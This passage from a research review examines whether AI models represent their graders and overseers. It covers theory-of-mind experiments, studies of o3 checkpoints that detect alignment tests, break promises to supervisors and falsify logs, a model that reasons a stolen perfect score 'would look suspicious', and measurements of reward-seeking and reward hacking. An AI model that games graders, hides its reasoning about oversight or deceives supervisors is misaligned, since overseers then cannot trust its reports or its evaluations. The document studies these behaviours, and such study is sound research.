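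*The Evolution of “Theory of Mind”* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2014), an earlier draft about the same experiment, reached different conclusions about where the learning came from. It found that success depended on how many relevant choices all the second movers in the session had made, and that choices by a player's own partners had no significant effect. The 2017 analysis, which measured the available information differently, found that only the partners' choices mattered. Both found that people carry something over to new games, but their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about saying exactly what.

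Kimbrough and colleagues also gave the players a questionnaire about autistic traits. Players with few such traits gained 13 points when the answer required a consistent ranking, while those with many did 6 points worse. This might show that the game measures mindreading, but the difference may not be specific to reasoning about preferences, because players with few autistic traits also gained more from simply repeating a game (12 points, compared with 1).

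### Outcomes that nobody has seen

A predictor with a complete ranking of the old outcomes still can't tell from it where a new one belongs. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, make this criticism of Robalino and Robson's players, who have to learn about each new outcome from scratch. The same problem arises with the reviewer's new contract. She has never chosen between checking a change and risking a loss of 40, so the predictor can't determine what she will do from her past choices alone. It has to know how her choices depend on the size of the loss.

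Qi and Vul's simulated players use such a rule. Each player tries to maximize

own payoff + λ × the other player's payoff,

where λ is 0 for a selfish player, positive for an altruistic one and negative for a spiteful one. Some players assume that their opponent is equally likely to choose either action. Others infer the opponent's λ from earlier choices and use it to predict the next one, even in a game with entirely new payoffs. Qi and Vul compared both kinds with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last action.

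The first games were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Tit-for-tat and both kinds of selfish player earned similar amounts on average. In a simulation where successful strategies spread, tit-for-tat took over.

Tit-for-tat did badly when Qi and Vul drew the payoffs from all games that are symmetric between the two players. Inferring λ still brought no overall advantage, and the simulation settled at about 70% selfish players who didn't infer it and 30% who did. Selfish players who inferred λ took over only when the games no longer had to be symmetric, and tit-for-tat then did no better than choosing at random.

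The results are mixed partly because the inference assumes an opponent who has a fixed λ and doesn't try to predict anyone. It works well against such an opponent but misjudges tit-for-tat and players who also infer λ. An AI agent could make a similar mistake if it models its reviewer as indifferent to what it is doing when she is actually trying to predict it.

Behavior can also fail to reveal what someone wants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, slightly spiteful and extremely spiteful players both defect, so a long record of defection shows that λ is low but not how low. The log for modules A and B likewise left the reviewer's threshold uncertain. Estimates of λ were more accurate when the games were more varied, just as module C narrowed the range for the threshold.

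The tournaments show that a model of what others want can become more useful as games become more varied. They don't show that such a model would beat a good strategy for predicting choices from past behavior, because no such strategy took part. Tit-for-tat ignores payoffs, and the other rival treats its opponent's choices as random. A fairer comparison would have included a rival that had learned from many earlier opponents how choices vary with payoffs.

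### A neural network in a feeding contest

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) tested a small neural network that could learn from varied examples. The task was based on feeding contests for chimpanzees. A large treat and a small one are hidden in two of five boxes, and the network has to pick a box. An opponent, if present, wins any contest for the same box, so the network should pick the best treat the opponent won't take. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view while the treats arrive or change places.

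The opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about the location of each of the two treats, which gives nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues created a version of each with the opponent present and another with the opponent absent, for a total of 18 "regimes". The network could process images and remember earlier steps, but it had no component designed to represent another player's beliefs.

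The networks chose correctly at least 97% of the time in the regimes they had trained on, even when these included all 18. Networks trained on a narrow subset did much worse in the other regimes. For example, some trained on every trial without an opponent, plus the trials in which an opponent knew where both treats were. They didn't generalize well to opponents that had false beliefs, or no beliefs, about where the treats were.

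Every training trial with an opponent fitted both the rule "take the small treat if there is an opponent" and the rule "take the small treat if the opponent knows where the large one is". The data did not favor the second rule over the first, just as the reviewer's log did not show why she skipped module B.

Michelson and colleagues also compared matching regimes, in which the opponent was in the same state about both treats, with mixed regimes, in which it was in different states. When an opponent was present, networks trained on matching regimes and tested on mixed ones were on average 10.2 percentage points more accurate than networks trained on mixed regimes and tested on matching ones. This difference varied widely between pairs of regimes, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one pair. Michelson and colleagues had considered that training on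 mixed regimes might transfer better, because chimpanzees seem to have trouble with an opponent who is informed about only one of two pieces of food.

Even a perfect mindreader would have needed examples to avoid some of these failures. An opponent that had seen neither treat went to the nearest box because the designers had programmed it to, and nobody could have inferred this from the opponent's lack of information. The network was also tiny by current standards and had no experience outside the game, so its results are weak evidence about large models.

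In the follow-up, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda examined which parts of the problem are hard to learn. They built a program with separate modules for what the player sees, what the opponent sees, where each thinks the treats are and which box each will choose. With hand-written rules in every module, the program was always right. They then replaced individual modules with neural networks and trained these networks on increasingly varied trials.

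The module representing the opponent's beliefs could handle more complex cases, including false beliefs, after training that included some simple cases of uninformed opponents. The module that detected when the opponent's view was blocked did much worse. Programs that had to learn this module chose correctly in only 40–52% of the complex trials after training on the simpler ones. Sharing learned modules between the player and the opponent, so that the program could apply its own experience to the opponent, helped little.

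The follow-up gives some evidence that mindreading does not by itself solve the problem of new circumstances. Its program was built to represent the opponent's beliefs and had correct rules for using them, but it still failed when it had learned from too few examples what the opponent could see. A predictor that attributes beliefs to a reviewer will have the same trouble if it misjudges which messages reach her.

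### Learning from many changes

A defender of oversight as dynamics can accept all these failures and attribute them to too narrow a range of experience. The network did well once its training covered every regime. Similarly, an agent that has watched many reviewers through many changes of contract can learn how they respond to a change, as it learns any other regularity.

Suppose the agent's records cover 200 reviewers, with error rates from 1% to 30% and missed errors costing between 5 and 100. A check always costs 2. The agent finds that reviewers tend to check when the error rate multiplied by the cost of a missed error exceeds 2. For module B under the new contract, the product is 6% × 40 = 2.4. The agent may never have seen this combination, but it has seen reviewers check at 12% × 20, which gives the same product. It correctly predicts that the reviewer will check B, using only observable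 quantities.

This reply is strong because Lucas's criticism applies to relationships that leave out the policy, and this rule includes it. Large language models also learn from text about many different rules and incentives and how people react when these change, so their experience isn't limited to one reviewer or one contract.

An agent trained on many cases may still not learn a rule that extends to new ones. If it relies on a table with an entry for each combination of error rate and loss per error, it can't make a prediction when the entry is empty. It can if it instead multiplies the two numbers to get the loss the reviewer can expect from not checking. An intentional-stance predictor would calculate the same quantity, so the remaining disagreement is about whether this calculation amounts to attributing a desire to the reviewer.

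### What robust agents must have learned

Two mathematical results concern what such an agent must learn, however its developers train it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that any agent that still makes good decisions in a task under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. A causal model describes which things affect which, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of changing one of them.

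A simple case shows why adapting well requires this knowledge. Suppose testing a change to module B before submitting it lowers an agent's utility by 1.5. An untested change has a 6% chance of containing an error, and an error that the reviewer finds lowers the agent's utility by 50. If she checks with probability *r*, skipping the test lowers utility by 0.06 × 50 × *r* = 3*r* on average. The agent should therefore test whenever *r* is above 50%.

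Now the company starts auditing a randomly chosen share of changes and leaves the rest to a reviewer who checks 20% of them. If the company audits 37.5% of changes, the total probability of a check is 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, the level at which the agent should start testing. An agent that thought the reviewer checked 40% of the remaining changes would start testing when audits reached only about 17%, and would waste effort on unnecessary tests. So as the company varies the audit rate, we can work out how often the agent expects the reviewer to check from the rate at which it starts testing.

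The theorem extends this idea to whole networks of causes and effects. It makes the Lucas critique precise, because an agent that hasn't learned how its environment works must do badly under some of the changes. It also supports the dynamics view in one respect, since it applies however the agent was trained. Even an agent that learned only by adjusting to results would have to acquire the causal model if it became robust enough.

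*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a related result about agents that can pursue many goals over several steps. An observer can recover an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent that optimizes only for the next step can be optimal without having learned these probabilities. To get today's report approved, an agent may need to know only that leaving a note helps. To plan a year of submissions, when each approval affects how closely the reviewer looks at the next report, it needs to know how much the note helps and what happens afterwards.

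Richens and colleagues show that the probabilities recovered from a sufficiently capable general agent approximate the real ones. This differs from the easy attribution of beliefs and goals to any fixed rule. They contrast their result with theorems such as Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent satisfying certain rules of rationality behaves *as if* it had particular beliefs and were maximizing a particular utility, though those beliefs need not match the world.

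Neither theorem settles whether the agent's model represents what the overseer wants. The agent in the auditing example must have learned how often the reviewer checks, but it could have learned this as a frequency. If the company also varies the cost of a missed error, the agent must learn how her checking depends on that cost. A causal model can link the cost written in her contract directly to her checking, without a variable for how much she cares about it. As long as only the contract changes, adding that variable wouldn't improve the agent's predictions.

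The theorems also concern what an observer could reconstruct from the agent's choices, and they don't establish how the agent stores that information. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, whereas a reviewer's priorities are usually hidden. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty, which is closer to the situation an agent actually faces.

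A separate variable for what the reviewer wants is useful when something other than the contract can change her wants. Suppose the contract still sets a penalty of 40 for missed errors in module B, but she has resigned and will leave before anyone discovers them. A model that links the contract directly to her checking predicts that she will check B. But if she mainly wanted to avoid the penalty, she now has no reason to check either module, while she may check both if she wants to spare her colleagues the trouble.

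An agent with records of many departing reviewers could learn how they usually behave, but it would need separate records for reviewers who are about to be promoted or have just learned that the customer is a hospital. To predict how the first reviewer in each situation will behave, it would have to treat the contract, the resignation and the hospital as affecting one quantity, how much a missed error matters to the reviewer. If the agent also used that quantity to predict the reviewer's questions and missed deadlines, it would meet Whiten's criterion for mindreading, even if it had learned the quantity entirely from past behavior.

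## What do current AI models represent about their graders and monitors?

Before they answer, AI models sometimes write out reasoning about how someone or something will judge the answer. Developers can read this reasoning, change what a model has learned about its grader, and examine the model's internal states.

### Reasoning about what lies outside the scenario

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its scenario. In tabletop games, the word means choosing a character's action using knowledge from outside the game. Suppose a model is tested in the role of keeper of an airline's safety records. It is metagaming if it reasons about how the test's scoring script works, but not if it reasons about what the airline's manager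 will notice, because the manager is part of the story.

One kind of metagaming is recognizing an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A model can also metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in ordinary use, and it can be wrong about what the scoring rewards.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3, which are copies saved at different points during a stage of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. This stage was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training.

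During this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model stated that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Such statements never appeared in tests of hard engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by a monitor that read the model's reasoning, increased in both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In a test where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives also mattered. In another test, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training when it learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when scoring below the threshold would block it.

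Early in this training, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and they referred more often to oversight outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this change. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for various things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. In five alignment tests, it used that name more often than "OpenAI".

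It is hard to infer what a model represents from a word it uses. For example, a model might use "watchers" for anything that affects its score, even though the word suggests people who see and know things.

### Which stance does the reasoning take?

The excerpts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published, all from a late checkpoint, don't fit any one of Dennett's stances:

| The model's task | What it considers | Closest stance |
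|---|---|---|
| Fix software when the task is impossible | Whether hidden tests will run after it submits | Design |
| Record values that exceed a limit | Whether the scoring uses a language model to judge believability, or looks for keywords | Design |
| Give a review board a copy of its survey answers | Which answers will "produce 'CORRECT'" | None, since it only links answers to results |
| Give a review board a copy of its survey answers (another excerpt) | That "they can't check", but a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers | Mixed |
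| Answer questions without using code | Whether "they" can know that it used code | Intentional |

In the last excerpt, the model first supposes that "they can't know", then reasons that they will know because they will see the code it ran, and decides to follow the instruction. This reasoning works equally well if we replace "they will know" with "there will be a record", although it looks like mindreading because it infers what someone will know from what they can see. "They" may also refer to a monitoring program, and people say a spam filter "knows" about a message without attributing beliefs to the filter.

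A passage in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview is harder to translate in this way. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who finds a score suspicious is drawing a conclusion about how the model got it. But a program that flags unusually high scores would give the model a similar reason for concern.

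Because Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose the excerpts as illustrations, we can't infer from them how often the model takes each stance. It also isn't clear that the reasoning explains what the model does. In the survey test, the model increasingly reasoned about oversight and reward during training, but its rate of misbehavior fluctuated with no significant net change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that they couldn't tell directly from the model's reasoning why it misbehaved.

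A model can also keep reasoning about oversight after it stops writing that reasoning down. Between the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on how to distinguish these explanations. In the impossible software task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

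Metagaming appears to be much rarer in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures include only metagaming that the models expressed in writing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct method is to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This includes training gaming and similar behavior in tests or under a monitor.

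A reward-seeker behaves just like a model that cares about the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers need a case in which the grader rewards something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the project, gives an example. When a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers, the model answered 4.

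Prompts like this are an unreliable measure because a capable model may not believe the information or may recognize the conflict as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because the graders would actually reward that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers, all set in a world where a particular claim about the grader is true. The model learned to predict the documents' text, the same task as in its original training. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no example to imitate.

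The first claims concerned three harmless choices of coding style: whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail.

Teaching the model about the grader alone didn't work, because the model also inferred what other people wanted. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that a European law favored comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might infer from the grader's preference that users want comprehensions.

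The solution was to set two authorities against each other and train two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way around. Let G be the grader, D the developer, *f* a feature such as comprehensions, and R the share of a copy's answers that have the feature. The grader gap is

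R(G prefers *f*, D prefers not-*f*) − R(G prefers not-*f*, D prefers *f*).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, because the first copy always writes comprehensions and the second never does, while one that always follows the developer has a gap of −1. A model that ignores both has a gap of 0, because both copies write comprehensions at the same rate, whatever that rate is.

Differences between percentages can mislead near 0% and 100%, where there is little room for change. So for most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R ÷ (1 − R)), before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11.

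Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, after training each copy to please one authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and user was 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already favored the grader.

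### The trend over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from the same o3 training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. To make these comparisons, they separately trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three comparisons that included the grader. The other gaps changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to all authorities. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks but uncertain on some other tasks.

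The experiment on honesty used the same method. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while in the other copy's documents these roles are reversed. In the test, the model needs a certain tool to finish a coding task, but it can get access only by promising its supervisor not to use the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
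|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is 16 points for the early checkpoint and 78 for the late one, or about 0.7 and 4.2 in log-odds. In the last column, the leadership wants the task done whatever it takes, yet the late checkpoint nearly always kept its promise, so its honesty there was not obedience to its developer. The log test also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

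The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents. It was as if the model already assumed that the grader rewards completion, and changed its behavior only when it learned otherwise.

Another check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to "reward-hack", meaning to get high scores by cheating on the tests of their code. In the version based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. The documents didn't mention this model's way of cheating, which suggests that it had learned something more general than one trick. In the version based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply.

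The trend comes from one training run of one model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo did not become a reward-seeker, but the null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that reliably changed their models' behavior.

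### What the experiment establishes

The copies never received a reward for using comprehensions or double quotes while learning from the documents. They only read about the grader, and this changed how they wrote code in tasks that didn't mention those preferences. A habit formed by past rewards can't explain the difference between two copies of the same checkpoint. The late checkpoint must have some internal state that depends on what it has learned about the grader and affects its behavior.

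That state must also distinguish the grader from other authorities. Both copies read about both styles, so the difference in their behavior depends on *who* preferred which style. If the model had stored only that comprehensions are good, the two copies would have behaved alike.

The experiment does not show that the model has one variable for what the grader rewards. Each copy learned about a single choice, and a model could store the information as many separate associations. The gaps for the three style choices were highly correlated across models, which is some evidence of a common cause.

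The extra training may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' behavior on unrelated tasks before and after training. When they repeated an early version of the procedure five times with a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions varied only from 82% to 86%. But any two repetitions shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation may be larger.

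Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call a model a reward-seeker if it acts as though it chooses actions that it believes will lead to reward. They use this description only to predict what the model does, without claiming anything about "belief"-shaped mechanisms inside it. The experiment supports a somewhat stronger claim, because information about the grader changed the model's behavior, but it doesn't show how the model represents that information.

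### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Training might make a model more sensitive to its grader, and so widen the gap, because considering what the grader rewards is useful in almost every task, while most tricks work in only a few.

A developer with enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts could give 10 kinds of task 1,000 attempts each, or 1,000 kinds 10 attempts each. In the second case, training has few opportunities to reinforce a trick that works for only one kind of task, but all 10,000 attempts can still reinforce a strategy that works for every kind.

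*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) puts such arguments into mathematical form. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

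*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, sufficiently diverse training can make it dominant by the end. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity this takes.

A trait can also spread without being the reason for a high score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its basic form,

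change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness,

if offspring inherit the trait unchanged. In training, reward takes the place of fitness. The study includes a small artificial example in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action, but a trait is correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, closely following the equation. Reasoning about graders could likewise spread because it tends to accompany careful work, even if it adds nothing.

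None of this favors reward-seeking over every alternative. A model that reliably works out what the user wants also has a strategy for nearly every task, and it scores just as well when the grader is accurate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. The argument suggests that varied training favors reusable information about graders, much as a growing variety of games favored players who learned others' preferences. The kind of information it favors depends on what the graders are like.

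### A mechanism or a mind

In the experiment, the grader was an automated program that gave higher scores to code in a certain style. One of the synthetic documents reports that solutions with list comprehensions pass code quality checks 96% of the time. A model can use that figure like any other regularity, without attributing a desire to anything. Højmark and colleagues write that the grader "wants" or "prefers" comprehensions, but this could just mean that comprehensions score higher.

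In one of the documents about OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, an employee explains that the chief executive sees double quotes as a reflection of the company's core values. If the late checkpoint represents anybody's wishes, they are most likely the leadership's, yet the checkpoint tended to follow the scoring program instead. The clearest evidence that a current model predicts an overseeing process therefore concerns one it can predict from the design stance.

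The model's written reasoning fits this. In the promise test, one late copy recalled that the leadership treats every lie as a serious failure, then considered whether an honest refusal would pass. It reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and that these would fail, so the grader would mark the answer as a failure. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the grader believes.

A study by Anthropic researchers also hints that models respond to the presence of grading. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible. The model began to cheat habitually on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing harmful requests from users. It complied with such requests only when the prompt said its answer would be graded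 and a grader was clearly visible. A simple variable for whether a grader is present would be enough to produce this pattern.

### Looking inside the models

Anthropic publishes reports called system cards with its models. These contain evidence from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Højmark and colleagues summarize findings about two models released in 2026.

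Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a hypothetical grader would check, and adapted their answers to suit that grader. Using a monitor that reads the model's activations, Anthropic also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. This is evidence that the model's written reasoning is incomplete, though such a monitor can make mistakes.

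Anthropic studied Claude Fable 5 with linear probes, simple classifiers meant to detect specific information in a model's activations. The probes showed that the model internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit for reward from those that are harder to exploit. This distinction became stronger over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic altered the activations to weaken the representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward in training.

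This experiment comes closer than the document experiment to the test that the collapse claim about content requires, because Anthropic found a state inside the model, altered it and observed the effect. The drop in reward suggests that the model was using the state. The drop alone would be weak evidence, since many disturbances of a model's activations make it perform worse.

Højmark and colleagues describe the results as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. The results are also not evidence of mindreading, because whether an environment can be exploited is a fact about the environment. A model could represent that fact in great detail while treating oversight only as a process to predict, without attributing beliefs or desires to the overseers.

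### Do models represent what others know?

Højmark and colleagues changed only their models' beliefs about what the authorities favor, so their results don't show whether the models also represent what an overseer has learned.

Other researchers have looked for variables of this kind using stories about fictional characters. Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used linear probes to read from a model's activations whether a character's belief was true or false. When they shifted the activations in the directions the probes had identified, the model's answers to questions about beliefs changed greatly. The second result matters more because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

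Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out part of how a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 tracks what characters believe. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. If Bob can't see what Carla does, he doesn't know what is in the cup.

Researchers copied a language model's activations from one story into another and checked whether its answer changed as their hypothesis predicted. They found that the model gives each character, container and content an internal marker based on the order in which it appears, and uses these markers to look up which character put what into which container. If one character, Bob, can see another, Carla, the model creates another marker that connects the two, and uses it to include Carla's actions when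 it answers questions about Bob's beliefs.

This is good evidence that a language model can track what someone believes with reusable internal parts. It is unclear whether those parts represent belief or only exposure to evidence, and the same question arose with chimpanzees. The stories state who can see whom, so a record of who saw which event is enough to answer correctly.

Correct answers to familiar stories can also be misleading. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the standard version, someone who sees only the label believes that the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models,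 so its failure is little evidence of what they can do, but it is one more reason to test models on unfamiliar cases.

Even a model that handles all these stories might not use the same ability on its own overseers. Reading that Bob can't see Carla is much easier than inferring from a folder's log that a reviewer hasn't seen the latest draft. And if most of the graders in a model's training are programs that run fixed tests, the model may get little benefit from tracking what information they have.

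To find out, researchers could adapt the document experiment by training two copies of a model on documents about the same reviewer, with the same priorities. In one set she has read the corrected report, and in the other only the faulty draft. They would ask each copy to predict her verdict, her comments and what she tells her manager. For comparison, they could train another pair of copies on documents about a program that checks either the corrected report or an outdated version of it. If the model predicts that a colleague's remark at lunch would change the reviewer's verdict but not the program's, its predictions depend on more than which file each of them opened.
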